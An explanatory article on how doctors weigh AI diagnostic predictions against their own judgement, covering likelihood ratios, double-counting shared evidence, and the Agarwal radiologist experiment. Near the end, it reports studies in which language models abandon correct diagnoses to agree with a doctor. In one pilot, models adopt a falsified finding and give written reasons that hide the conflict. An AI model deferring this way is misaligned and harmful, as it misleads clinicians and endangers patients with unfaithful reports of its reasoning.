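| Doctor sees a shadow | 768 of 800 | 96 of 200 | 2 |
| Doctor sees no shadow | 132 of 200 | 54 of 800 | 9.8 |
| All patients | 900 of 1,000 | 150 of 1,000 | 6 |

Among patients with a shadow, the model gives a positive prediction for 96% of those with pneumonia and 48% of those without it, so a positive prediction adds little to what she could already see. It raises her odds from 1 to 9 to 2 to 9, or 18%, and she should not treat. If she assumes the prediction is independent of the shadow, she multiplies her odds by 6 instead, reaches 40%, and wrongly decides to treat, even though she knows the model's error rates exactly.

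The average ratio also misleads her in the other direction. Suppose she sees no shadow and puts the probability of pneumonia at 3%. The correct ratio of 9.8 raises it to 23%, so she should treat. If she uses the average ratio of 6, she gets only 16% and wrongly overrides the model. A positive prediction is the strongest evidence when she can't see what it is based on, which is probably also when she finds it hardest to believe.

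When the prediction is a score, a doctor can even move her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose that across all patients, a score of 60 is more common with pneumonia than without it. Among patients with a shadow as plain as this one, however, most of those with pneumonia score above 80. A 60 is then evidence against pneumonia for this patient, but a doctor who treats the score as independent of what she saw raises her estimate when she should lower it. Agarwal and colleagues call this mistake "signal dependence neglect." They show that when it reverses the direction of her update, seeing the prediction either leaves her decision unchanged or makes it worse.

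### Why free information can't hurt an ideal reasoner

An ideal reasoner is never better off not seeing the prediction, although all this may suggest that a doctor sometimes is. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent decision-maker always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds an early version of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and mentions another in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

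In symbols, if $a$ is an action, $u$ its utility and $s$ the prediction, then

$$\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)\mid s]\Big]$$

On the left she picks the best single action for all patients, while on the right she picks the best action for each prediction. She could still choose the same action every time, so the right side can't be smaller.

Suppose the doctor gives each of 1,000 patients a 10% chance of having pneumonia, and count a needless prescription as one unit of harm and a missed pneumonia as four. Without the prediction, she treats nobody and misses 100 cases, for a total of 400 units of harm. If she follows the model, she misses 10 cases and treats 135 healthy people, for a total of 175 units, which is 225 fewer.

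If 2% of 1,000 patients have the condition, treating nobody leads to a loss of 80 units and following the model leads to a loss of 155. An ideal reasoner would ignore the prediction and keep the loss at 80, so the prediction neither helps nor harms her. If 70% have the condition, treating everyone leads to a loss of 300 units and following the model leads to a loss of 325. A hospital that required its doctors to follow the software would therefore do harm in both groups, and Good's result doesn't rule this out because it depends on the reasoner being free to ignore the evidence.

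The theorem also assumes that she learns something for certain and updates her probabilities on it correctly, by the rule known as conditionalization. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends it to evidence that leaves her unsure what she has observed. But the gain is an expected gain, calculated from her own probabilities, and if those are wrong about the model, she can end up worse off.

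The doctor who counts the shadow twice does worse with the model than without it. Suppose she has 1,000 patients with a visible shadow, each with a 10% chance of pneumonia. She expects a loss of 175 units from following the model, which would be correct if the prediction were independent. But the model gives a positive prediction for 96 of the 100 patients with pneumonia and 432 of the 900 without it. By following it, she misses 4 cases and treats 432 people needlessly, for a loss of 448 units. Without the model, she would have treated nobody, for a loss of 400 units.

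Agarwal and colleagues show that a doctor who merely gives the prediction too little weight never decides worse for having seen it, as long as she weighs her own evidence correctly. Her estimate moves in the right direction but not far enough, so whenever the prediction changes her decision, it would have changed an ideal reasoner's decision too. If she used a ratio of 1.5 instead of 6, her estimate would rise only from 10% to 14%, and she would treat nobody. She would lose the benefit of the model but be no worse off than without it. Giving the prediction too much weight is riskier, because her estimate can cross the treatment threshold when it shouldn't. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists on average gave the prediction too little weight and also treated it as independent of their own reading.

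Showing the predictions can also take up the doctor's time. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) points out that advice can improve an expert's judgment only when the two disagree, and that experts spend time resolving the disagreement. Among the 1,000 patients at 2%, the model would give 165 positive predictions. None of them should change what the doctor does, but she might stop to reconsider each one. The paper concludes that software should sometimes withhold its advice, and the arithmetic for patients like these supports that conclusion even if the doctor reasons perfectly.

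### How much a prediction adds

The model in these examples never changed, but it was worth 225 units per 1,000 patients in one case and nothing in another. A figure for the model's accuracy can't show this. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, propose the marginal value of the prediction instead:

$$v(A \mid H) = v(A, H) - v(H)$$

Here $H$ is what the human knows, $A$ is the AI's prediction, and $v$ is how much a piece of information reduces the expected loss if someone uses it as well as possible. The marginal value is the most the prediction could add to what the doctor already knows.

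The value a prediction adds to what a person already knows can be far below its value alone, as when an expert has already extracted the same evidence from the same X-ray. It can also be far higher. In one example, a disease affects 0.1% of patients, and a doctor and a model each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. If only one result is known and it is positive, the probability of disease is 6.5%, too low for a treatment that requires high confidence in the diagnosis. If both are positive and their errors are independent, the probability is 83.1%.

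*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines a similar quantity but measures it against the decisions people actually made. The value can be low because the prediction has little to do with the disease, or because people have already used the information in it. In the paper's online experiment, people improved more on their unaided decisions when they worked with a model that scored higher on this measure. This is some evidence that marginal value matters for ordinary users as well as ideal ones.

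The marginal value is still only an upper limit. For common measures of error, such as squared error, Amin and colleagues prove that the actual benefit is the marginal value minus a penalty:

$$\text{loss alone} - \text{loss with the prediction} = v(A \mid H) - \text{penalty}$$

The penalty measures how far the person's decisions are from those of an ideal reasoner with the same information. If the penalty exceeds the prediction's marginal value, showing the prediction does harm. A more accurate model doesn't necessarily fix this, because people may also misuse it more.

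### When a weak model makes the doctor worse

To find out when the penalty outweighs the benefit, Amin and colleagues consider a doctor who double-counts and makes no other mistake. She has to estimate a number, such as how severe an infection is, and there are many equally informative clues. She averages the clues she has, and the prediction is the average of the clues the model has. The overlap $\lambda$ is the share of the model's clues that the doctor already has. She knows how accurate she and the model each are, but she combines the two averages as if they had no clues in common.

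Suppose the doctor has nine clues, and her general knowledge of the usual severity of such infections is as informative as nine more. She already has two-thirds of the model's clues. The paper's formulas then give these expected squared errors, where lower is better and general knowledge alone would give 1.

| Model's clues (shared with doctor) | Doctor alone | Model alone | Double-counting doctor with prediction | Ideal reasoner with prediction |
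|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (2) | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.510 | 0.489 |
| 9 (6) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 12 (8) | 0.500 | 0.429 | 0.460 | 0.423 |

The three-clue model is informative because it has one clue that the doctor lacks, and an ideal reasoner improves by using its prediction. The double-counting doctor gets worse, because giving extra weight to the two clues she already has hurts her accuracy more than the new clue helps it. A model with nine clues is as accurate as she is, and together they do better than either alone, which is called complementarity. A model with twelve clues would do better alone than with her.

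In general, the prediction always helps her if less than half of the model's clues are ones she already has. If more than half are, it helps only when

$$\tau_A > (2\lambda - 1)(\tau_0 + \tau_H)$$

where $\tau_A$, $\tau_H$ and $\tau_0$ are the precisions (one divided by the variance) of the prediction, the doctor's information and her general knowledge. In the example this works out at six clues. Below that, an informative model makes her worse than she was alone. As the overlap grows, the model must be stronger before it helps, and in this example, once the overlap passes three-quarters, the doctor with the prediction is never the best of the three options, however good the model is.

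Amin and colleagues argue that a better model of the same kind won't overlap less with what people already notice, because it picks up new clues and familiar ones in about the same proportion. A new source of data could reduce the overlap. On this view, an X-ray classifier trained on ten times as many images would still overlap heavily with a radiologist, but one that also used months of laboratory results might not. Amin and colleagues recommend training models to predict what people miss.

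They also conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice as models improve. This conclusion assumes that the doctor never learns to allow for the overlap. If she combined the evidence ideally, she would always add something to the model's prediction.

Weak models do some harm in this theory, but not much. In the three-clue case the doctor's error rises by 2%, and Amin and colleagues' formula implies that the rise can never exceed one-eighth of her error without the prediction. The theory leaves out doctors who give the prediction too little weight, which would reduce the double-counting, and those who give it too much, which would make it worse. Nobody can yet say where a real hospital department would fall in the table, because they leave the measurement of overlap to future work.

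### What the doctor would need to know

To apply the odds rule, a doctor needs to know her own probability before seeing the prediction, how bad each of the two mistakes would be, and the likelihood ratio of this prediction given everything she has already taken into account. The likelihood ratio is much harder to get than the other two. She can at least form a view about those, although *Likelihood ratios* lists having to estimate the prior probability as a weakness of the method.

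She would first need the model's error rates for patients like hers, because the published rates may come from a different group. Suppose that among her patients the specificity is still 85%, but the sensitivity is 58% instead of 90%. One commercial algorithm found 58% of pneumonias in feverish emergency patients. A doctor who puts the chance of pneumonia at 35% and then sees a negative prediction should lower her estimate to about 21% and treat. If she assumes 90% sensitivity, she lowers it to 6% and sends the patient home without antibiotics.

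She would also need to know what the prediction is based on. Agarwal and colleagues told their radiologists that the model used only the X-ray, and showed them fifty example patients with the model's output. Many users get less information than this, but a radiologist could still tell only that the prediction overlaps with her own reading, not by how much. No doctor can work out the correct answer in her head during a shift. To do so, the researchers needed readings of the same patients by the same radiologists with and without the prediction, and then trained another machine learning model on the unaided readings and the first model's output.

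Amin and colleagues say that ideal use of a prediction requires knowing how the person's judgment and the model's prediction depend on each other, including when they tend to agree and when each is more likely to be right. They think people are far from knowing this in most real settings, which seems hard to dispute.

A hospital could find out some of this for the doctor. Guo and colleagues' method needs past cases with the unaided decision, the prediction and the true diagnosis. It estimates the best results anyone could get from the decisions alone, then from the decisions and predictions together, and takes the difference. But a record of only "treated" or "not treated" omits part of what the doctor knew, because she withholds antibiotics at a probability of either 2% or 15%. The method could therefore count information she already had as coming from the prediction. A better approach would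 be for doctors to record a probability, and whether they can see a shadow, before the software shows its result. With enough confirmed diagnoses, the hospital could then calculate separate likelihood ratios for patients with and without a visible shadow and print the relevant one beside the prediction.

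## How people weigh the prediction against their own judgement

A doctor who has no such likelihood ratio beside the prediction must judge for herself how much it should count. Psychologists have a simple way to measure how much people let advice count in judge–advisor experiments. They call it the weight on advice:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

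Suppose a doctor first puts the probability of pneumonia at 30%, sees a prediction of 80% and settles on 40%. She has moved 10 of the 50 percentage points between her first estimate and the prediction, so her weight on advice is 0.2. It would have been 0 if she had stayed at 30% and 1 if she had moved to 80%.

People tend to give other people's advice too little weight relative to their own first opinion, according to research reviewed in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026). One common explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the advisor's. The discount may have little to do with whether the advice comes from a machine. In an experiment by Vodrahalli and others, lay people received the same advice under a human or an AI label. Kovach and colleagues plotted the data and found that people changed their answers by similar amounts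 under both labels.

A low weight isn't necessarily a mistake. Two equally accurate people whose errors are unrelated would do best to average their answers, which means a weight of 0.5. But a doctor who has already taken account of a shadow on the X-ray should move less, because the prediction may rest on the same shadow. Researchers can't tell her from someone who is merely stubborn by looking only at the weight on advice. They also can't calculate that weight when the prediction is a plain label such as "pneumonia", since there is no number to move towards. To find out whether doctors give predictions too little weight, researchers have to compare the doctors' answers with those of an ideal reasoner.

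### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues made this comparison with 227 professional radiologists and the records of 324 past patients at Stanford. A radiologist saw each chest X-ray either by itself or with a model's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The model was CheXpert, which Stanford researchers published in 2019 and trained on about 224,000 X-rays. It uses only the image to estimate the probability of each of several findings. The clinical history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, so the radiologists sometimes had information that the model lacked.

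The main analysis covers the radiologists' probabilities for two broad findings. One is airspace opacity, which is cloudiness in the lung caused by pneumonia and several other conditions. The other is an abnormality of the heart or the space around it. To get a correct answer for each patient, five experienced chest specialists at Mount Sinai read all 324 cases with the clinical history. A finding counted as present if the average of their five probabilities was above 50%.

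Some of the radiologists read the same case both with and without the prediction, which makes it possible to measure how much the prediction changed their answers. If only the final answer is known, a doctor who says 40% after a positive prediction may have raised their estimate from 10%, or may have started at 40% and ignored the prediction. Radiologists also differ greatly in skill, so comparing a group that saw predictions with one that didn't would require a very large and expensive sample.

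The difficulty is that a doctor may remember a case. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used three designs:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 in each of the four conditions, and never saw a patient twice.
- 33 radiologists at a Vietnamese hospital group read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the prediction and then read them again with it.

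Memory doesn't seem to have distorted the results much. In the Vietnamese group, radiologists moved towards a prediction that was on the screen, but not towards one they had seen only in an earlier session. Average results were also similar across the three designs.

### A better model and no better diagnoses

The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Accuracy here is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the finding gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model reached 0.85. A statistical formula that combined the model's probability with the probability a radiologist gave unaided reached 0.88, so the radiologists' judgements added useful information.

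Seeing the model's predictions reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the model's by about 18%, but it didn't bring the radiologists closer to the specialists' answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average distance from that answer was 0.226 without the prediction or the clinical history. The prediction increased this distance by 0.003, with a standard error of 0.004. The clinical history reduced it by 0.009, or 4%, a small but detectable gain. Radiologists also took about 4% longer when they had the predictions.

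The average effect of zero combines gains in some cases with losses in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the model gave a finding a low probability, below 20%, and less accurate when the probability was in the middle of the range. The prediction also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that the patient didn't have the finding. For example, a radiologist who had correctly dismissed a faint shadow could start to doubt herself after seeing a prediction of 40%.

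How good the model looks depends on whose opinion counts as correct. When Agarwal and colleagues judged correctness by the other participants' average answers instead of the five specialists' answers, the model beat only 43% to 48% of the radiologists. The average effect of showing predictions depends less on this choice, and showing them has no substantial benefit under any of the standards. For radiologists without the clinical history, the effect ranges from an improvement of 0.006 to a deterioration of 0.019 across the alternative standards. The 0.019 deterioration comes from a standard based on unaided readings, which probably favours unaided radiologists.

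### Separate weights for the doctor and the model

To explain these results, Agarwal and colleagues use an equation based on work by the economist David Grether. It is the odds rule for an ideal reasoner, written in logarithms and with two weights added:

$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \cdot \log(\text{likelihood ratio}) + d \cdot \log(\text{own odds})$$

The doctor's own odds are those she would give without the prediction. An ideal reasoner has $b = d = 1$ and uses the likelihood ratio that is correct given everything she has already seen.

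In this equation, automation bias means $b > d$, so the doctor gives the prediction too much weight relative to her own information. Automation neglect means $b < d$, so she gives it too little. This definition of automation bias is narrower than the FDA's because it concerns only the relative weights, not whether the doctor checked anything. In signal dependence neglect, the doctor uses the average likelihood ratio for all patients, which she can do whatever her weights are.

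Agarwal and colleagues fitted several versions of the equation to the cases that the same radiologist had read both ways. Even without a prediction, a person who reads an X-ray twice doesn't give exactly the same probability, so the researchers used other radiologists' readings of the same case to correct for this noise. In the version that fit best, radiologists used the average ratio, with $b = 0.26$ and $d = 0.88$. On average, the radiologists therefore showed both automation neglect and signal dependence neglect.

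In the made-up pneumonia model, a positive prediction has a likelihood ratio of 6. A doctor who starts with a 10% probability of pneumonia should move to 40% if the prediction is independent of what she knows. With the estimated weights, she moves only to 19%. If her threshold for treatment is 20%, she withholds the antibiotics.

The two mistakes, counting the same evidence twice and discounting the prediction, can also cancel out. For patients with a visible shadow, the correct ratio in that example was only 2, so a doctor who starts at 10% should move to 18%. If she wrongly uses 6 but gives it a weight of 0.26, she gets to 19%, which is nearly right. When there is no shadow, the correct ratio is 9.8, and a doctor who starts at 3% should move to 23%, but the same method takes her only to 7%. Discounting does the most harm when the prediction contains new information.

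It can't protect her when the average ratio points in the wrong direction. Agarwal and colleagues grouped the readings by how the correct adjustment compared with the one implied by the average ratio.

| Correct adjustment compared with the average one | Share of readings | Effect of the prediction on distance from the specialists' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction, at least as large | 25.1% | −0.095 (better) |
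| Same direction, smaller | 52.4% | +0.032 (worse) |
| Opposite direction | 22.5% | +0.042 (worse) |

Weighted by their shares of the readings, the three effects add up to about +0.002. Losses across three quarters of the readings nearly cancelled the large gain in the other quarter.

Intermediate predictions did harm for a related reason. The two main findings were present in about 15% of cases, so a prediction of 30% from a well-calibrated model is, by itself, a reason to raise one's estimate. But a radiologist who has looked at the same X-ray may already have raised her estimate further than the model's 30% warrants. In the experiment, radiologists raised their probabilities when the model's was between 20% and 60%, whereas an ideal reasoner with the same information would have lowered them on average. Giving the prediction too little weight can't alone produce that pattern.

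Fear of liability does not seem to explain it, because the radiologists lowered their estimates when the model was confident that a finding was absent. A radiologist who dreads missing something could report whichever probability is higher, her own or the model's, but then she would never lower her estimate.

The evidence for automation neglect is weaker than the two estimates suggest, because it depends on the radiologists' stated probabilities being accurate. Someone who says 90% may be right only 70% of the time. When Agarwal and colleagues corrected the unaided probabilities for this, the weights were almost equal, at 0.60 for the prediction and 0.64 for the radiologist's own judgement. The version with the average likelihood ratio still fitted much better than the alternatives, although none fitted well. It therefore seems safer to conclude that radiologists count shared evidence twice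 than that they strongly favour their own judgement. Results also varied between radiologists, 48% of whom did better with the predictions than without them.

### Giving the case to the doctor or the model

A hospital might do better not to make doctors combine a model's prediction with their own judgement if they do it badly. Agarwal and colleagues consider a system that uses the model's prediction to assign each case to the model alone, a radiologist who doesn't see the prediction, or a radiologist who does. A radiologist's reading costs $10 and the model's costs nothing. They keep the estimate that a false alarm is half as bad as a missed finding. Nobody knows what a missed finding costs in dollars, so they repeat the calculation for many values.

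For airspace opacity, the best system leaves almost every case to the model if a missed finding costs less than $100. As that cost rises, it becomes worth paying radiologists to take part in more cases, up to 51%. In most of those cases they should not see the prediction, because radiologists did better without it when the model was uncertain. Predictions helped them most when the model was confident that the finding was absent, but the model alone did even better in those cases.

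Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists should work "next to as opposed to with AI". If radiologists were ideal reasoners, far more cases would go to a radiologist who sees the prediction. Even then, if a missed finding cost $10,000, the system would leave 21% of cases to the model, because the radiologist would make the same decision. The recommendation therefore depends on how radiologists currently use predictions, and would change if training corrected their mistakes.

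The system that makes the least harmful decisions would also save a lot of radiologist time, worth $4.90 per case, compared with having a radiologist read everything unaided. But the calculation treats one finding at a time. A radiologist who opens an X-ray to look for a broken rib will see the lungs anyway, so leaving the airspace opacity to the model saves less than it appears to. Agarwal and colleagues say their approach best suits cases where the treating doctor is clearly asking about one finding. They also leave open whether radiologists would behave differently if they knew the system had already removed the easy cases.

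There are further reasons for caution about applying the result in a hospital:

- The radiologists read old cases remotely and nobody was waiting for treatment. Their accuracy was similar to that of the radiologists who had originally read the X-rays, though, and a bonus of $120 for accuracy made no significant difference.
- The correct answer was the specialists' consensus and not a CT scan, so a radiologist or model that detected something the specialists missed would count as wrong.
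- CheXpert is a 2019 model. A newer one might deserve more cases of its own, or might detect more of what radiologists overlook.
- The radiologists got no feedback while they worked, so the experiment can't show what they would learn from months of use.

Agarwal and colleagues circulated earlier versions of the paper as National Bureau of Economic Research working papers, which don't go through peer review. They registered the experiment in advance, but not the procedure for estimating the weights.

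### Moving furthest when most certain

It may be too simple to assume that people give the prediction a single weight. Kovach and colleagues tested this with 377 US residents, who each looked at 160 photographs of faces and gave the probability that the person was over 21. After each answer, participants saw a label, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", from a model that was right about 76% of the time, and could change their answer. Bonuses depended equally on the first and final answers, so nobody gained by giving less than their best first answer.

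People kept their answer in 78.6% of cases, and 32 people never changed one. Often the model's label already matched the answer they were leaning towards, so they had little reason to change. Their accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.2%, less than a third of the way to the model's accuracy. Most would have been right more often if they had always followed the model.

When people did move, they gave the label too much weight where they seemed most certain and too little where they were unsure, compared with what Grether's equation implies. Participants who had put the probability of "over 21" at 10% or less and then saw "Over 21" moved on average from 2.5% to 31.8%. The label's likelihood ratio was 2.75, so an ideal reasoner who treated it as independent evidence would have moved only to about 7%. Those who had said between 40% and 50% moved by 8 points, compared with about 24 under the same calculation.

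People may be less certain than their first answers suggest. About one first answer in seven was 96% or higher, yet first answers were right only 62% of the time overall. Someone who sets the slider to 2% may have only a strong hunch, and it is sensible to revise that a lot after seeing a prediction. As with the radiologists, researchers can't tell how much weight a person gives a prediction without knowing what her stated probability means.

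A rule known as weighted inertial updating fits the averages better. Under this rule, people keep their answer if it already agrees with the label. Otherwise they move part of the way towards 50%, which is the nearest answer that doesn't contradict the label:

$$\text{final} = w \cdot \text{first} + (1 - w) \cdot 0.5$$

Kovach and colleagues estimated $w$ at 0.44, so people who disagreed with the label moved a little over half the distance to 50%. With this one number, the rule captures 91% of the predictable variation in the average data, compared with 42% for a version of Grether's equation with three adjustable numbers. But Grether's equation fitted about a third of participants better than a more flexible form of the rule did.

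Half the participants also saw the model's overall accuracy and its accuracy for each age group, but this made almost no difference to how they changed their answers. People who rated the model's accuracy 20 points higher gave it about 0.07 more weight, a modest difference given the average weight of 0.34. People who were more confident in their own first answers gave it less weight. A hospital that only prints "90% sensitivity" beside a prediction shouldn't expect doctors to convert that into a likelihood ratio.

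These were lay people looking at faces, and they saw a label where the radiologists saw a probability, so Kovach and colleagues re-analysed the radiologists' data. When the model's probability was above 66% or below 33%, radiologists who had been nearly certain of the opposite changed their assessments more than those with intermediate views. Kovach and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, partly because contradiction is harder to define when the advice is a number. Agarwal and colleagues had tried a more flexible version of their equation and found almost the same boundary between treating and not treating. The simple weights may therefore be good enough for doctors near their treatment threshold but understate how much a confident doctor changes her assessment when the model contradicts her.

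### When the disease is rare

People may also give too little weight to how common a disease is, an error called base-rate neglect. It is easiest to see when the prediction is a label. Suppose the pneumonia model, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, classifies X-rays from 1,000 patients. If half the patients have pneumonia, it correctly flags 450 and wrongly flags 75, so 86% of its positive predictions are right. If only 20 have pneumonia, it correctly flags 18 and wrongly flags 147, so 11% are right. A doctor who takes "positive" to mean that pneumonia is very likely, because the model is usually accurate, will be badly wrong about the second group.

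Class imbalance, where one answer is much more common than the other, also makes accuracy a poor guide to whether people should follow a prediction. Among the patients just described, a program that labelled everyone "no pneumonia" would be right 980 times in 1,000 but would miss every case of pneumonia.

In Grether's equation, a value of $d$ below 1 can represent base-rate neglect, because the base rate is part of the doctor's own odds. Kovach and colleagues estimated the corresponding weight at 0.78 in their experiment. A person with that weight treats a 2% probability as nearly 5% and a 30% probability as 34%, so the distortion is proportionally much larger for rare conditions.

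This is weak evidence about how people use base rates. A doctor's own odds also include what she has seen on the X-ray, so a low $d$ could mean that she mistrusts her reading, not that she forgets how rare the disease is. In the experiment with faces, half the people pictured were over 21, and participants didn't know the proportion. The radiologists' two main findings were present in about 15% of cases. Neither experiment therefore shows how people treat predictions about a disease that affects one patient in a hundred, where neglecting the base rate would do the most damage. Showing a calibrated probability instead of a label should help, since a probability such as "11%" already takes the base rate into account, unlike the label "positive".

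### Discounting predictions and accepting wrong ones

People who give predictions too little weight on average can still accept wrong ones, as radiologists did in a mammography experiment with planted errors. We can infer little from a low average weight about which predictions a person follows. The physician and the software in Mardin disagreed about 200 patients, and the software was right about 125 of them. Suppose the physician had followed it in 40% of those disagreements, chosen at random. She would have followed 50 correct predictions and rejected 75, so on average she would have relied on the software too little. She would also have followed 30 wrong predictions, each causing a mistake she would not have made alone. She would have ended up with 791 correct answers, against 821 for the software alone.

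The participants who judged faces seem to have distinguished little between the model's right and wrong predictions. They left nearly the same range of first answers unchanged in both cases. This is understandable, because they had only the photograph to go on, and someone who could reliably tell when the model was wrong about a face would have little need for its prediction.

People can also give a prediction too little weight and still follow it, because a decision is all or nothing and a small change in probability can change it when they are near their threshold. Suppose a doctor puts the probability of pneumonia at 15% and treats above 20%. If a positive prediction is independent evidence, it should raise her probability to 51%. With the radiologists' estimated weights, her probability rises only to 26%, less than a third of the increase it should have, but she still treats. If the patient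 doesn't have pneumonia, she has followed a wrong prediction even though she gave it too little weight.

Experiments that ask for an answer before showing the prediction may also miss the most serious kind of acceptance, in which people follow the prediction without forming a judgement of their own. Participants who judged faces had to answer first, which probably made them more attached to their answers. A doctor who sees the prediction from the start may read "no pneumonia" and glance at the X-ray only long enough to confirm it.

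## What people look at when deciding on a single case

A doctor who disagrees with a prediction can't look up the right answer, so she relies on cues, which are signs that the prediction may be right or wrong. A cue can be on the screen, like a confidence score, or in her own mind, like a strong feeling that the lung is clear. It can make her more accurate only if it is more common with right predictions than with wrong ones, or the other way round. A cue that is equally common with both can still change her decision.

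### Whether the prediction agrees with her

Agreement with a prediction can be a good cue that it is right. In the Mardin data, the physician agreed with 85% of the software's right predictions and 24% of its wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 3.5 in favour of the prediction. When the two agreed, they were right for 97% of patients.

A doctor who agrees with a model's prediction doesn't have to decide whether to follow it. If she disagrees with it about whether a finding is present, she knows that either she or the model is wrong, but not which.

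People treat agreement as evidence. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of voice assistants for self-diagnosis, cites an experiment in which people became more certain of their first judgement when AI advice agreed with it. That is reasonable, but people who agree with an AI's conclusion may also examine its reasoning less, according to research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026). It is less clear how people respond to advice that contradicts them. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports that people often discount advice far from their own view, but also that clinicians in one study moved towards an algorithm's estimates even when they had strongly disagreed at first.

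A model's agreement with a person is good evidence that the person is right only if the model reached its answer independently. An X-ray classifier does, because its input doesn't include the doctor's opinion. But a doctor who consults a chatbot may well type in her suspicion along with the symptoms, which could influence the chatbot's answer.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured how language models' answers change when they are given an expert's opinion. The study tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first listed possible diagnoses from the case alone. It then received the same case with an expert's diagnoses and proposed next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis. The model's list included at least three of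 the expert's diagnoses in 65.8% of runs without the expert's input and 93.5% with it. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

In another condition, the doctor's list lacked the correct diagnosis, and the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often, on average, than when they worked alone. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. The expert's list raised the rate by 20.4 points, but that list contained the correct diagnosis, so a model could improve just by copying.

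Lopez and colleagues also tested what happened when a doctor argued with the model. The doctor argued for the right diagnosis if the model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis if the model had been right. The ratio in the last column, calculated from their figures, shows how much a doctor can learn when the model changes its answer to agree with hers.

| Model | Switched when the doctor was right | Switched when the doctor was wrong | Likelihood ratio |
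|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 1.03 |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 with the most reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 4.2 |

If GPT-4o drops its diagnosis when a doctor disagrees, she has learned almost nothing about whether she is right. It is stronger evidence that she is right if GPT-5 does so after long reasoning, but that model also kept its wrong diagnosis in about three quarters of the cases where the doctor was right.

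The doctors' arguments in these experiments were prepared texts, the cases were unusually hard, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. But a small pilot from August 2026 suggests that the problem persists. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) asked four Claude models yes-or-no questions about 20 medical images, then gave them a false finding. Claude Opus 5 changed its correct answer in 10 of 13 cases when a sentence attributed the finding to a radiologist, but in only 1 of 13 when it came from a software tool. The two findings also reached the model in different ways, so the attribution to a radiologist may not explain the difference. When the models switched to the wrong answer, their written reasons almost never mentioned the conflict and usually cited the image as support, so a doctor reading them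 would think the model had independently confirmed the finding.

A doctor can mostly avoid swaying the model by asking for its diagnoses before giving her own, which Lopez and colleagues recommend for models that conform easily. When a doctor's list left out the correct diagnosis, GPT-5's rate of including it fell from 75.5% to 65.1%, but adding a sentence that admitted doubt about the list removed that drop.

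### The model's confidence score

When the doctor and the model disagree, the confidence score could help her choose between them. Suppose the model makes predictions for 1,000 patients. It gives 800 of them a score of 95% and the other 200 a score of 65%, and both scores are accurate, so the model alone would diagnose 890 patients correctly. The doctor alone would diagnose 80% of each group correctly. If she follows the model where it shows 95% and keeps her own diagnosis where it shows 65%, she gets 760 and 160 right, or 920 in all.

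This rule requires the model to be calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often it is right, but calibration is not enough. A model that showed 89% for every patient would be perfectly calibrated, but the doctor couldn't tell its better predictions from its worse ones. An overconfident model might show 99% and 90% instead of 95% and 65%. Those scores would still be in the right order, but a doctor who took them literally would follow every prediction and get 890 right.

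Some evidence suggests that people can use scores well. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, describe experiments by Tejeda and colleagues in which people followed a nearly optimal strategy, varying their reliance on the AI with their own confidence, the AI's confidence and its overall performance. Steyvers and Kumar warn that some laboratory tasks are simple enough for people to work out a good strategy without much learning. By contrast, the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues lost accuracy when the model gave middling probabilities, which is when they most needed to rely on their own reading.

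A chatbot's answer often comes without a score, so the reader has only the wording to go on, and language models write fluently whether they are right or wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments with advisers that researchers had instructed to make false claims. Participants found language-model advisers more persuasive, likeable and reliable than human ones. Even without feedback, participants judged unhelpful assistants less persuasive and more deceptive than helpful ones. But only those who received feedback gave estimates of an assistant's error rate that reflected how helpful it was. The paper concludes that people often noticed signs of an adviser's quality but didn't let those signs affect how much they relied on it.

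People may still follow advice that is worded cautiously. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which people preferred advice that expressed uncertainty and were more likely to follow sensible advice when it came with an indication of confidence. But "possibly pneumonia" is useful to a doctor only if the model writes "possibly" more often when it is wrong. If a developer told a chatbot to hedge every answer, people would probably accept fewer of its answers, both right and wrong.

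### Her own confidence and expertise

A doctor can also consider how sure she is of her own diagnosis. If she is right more often when she feels sure, she should keep her diagnosis in those cases and follow the model more readily in the others.

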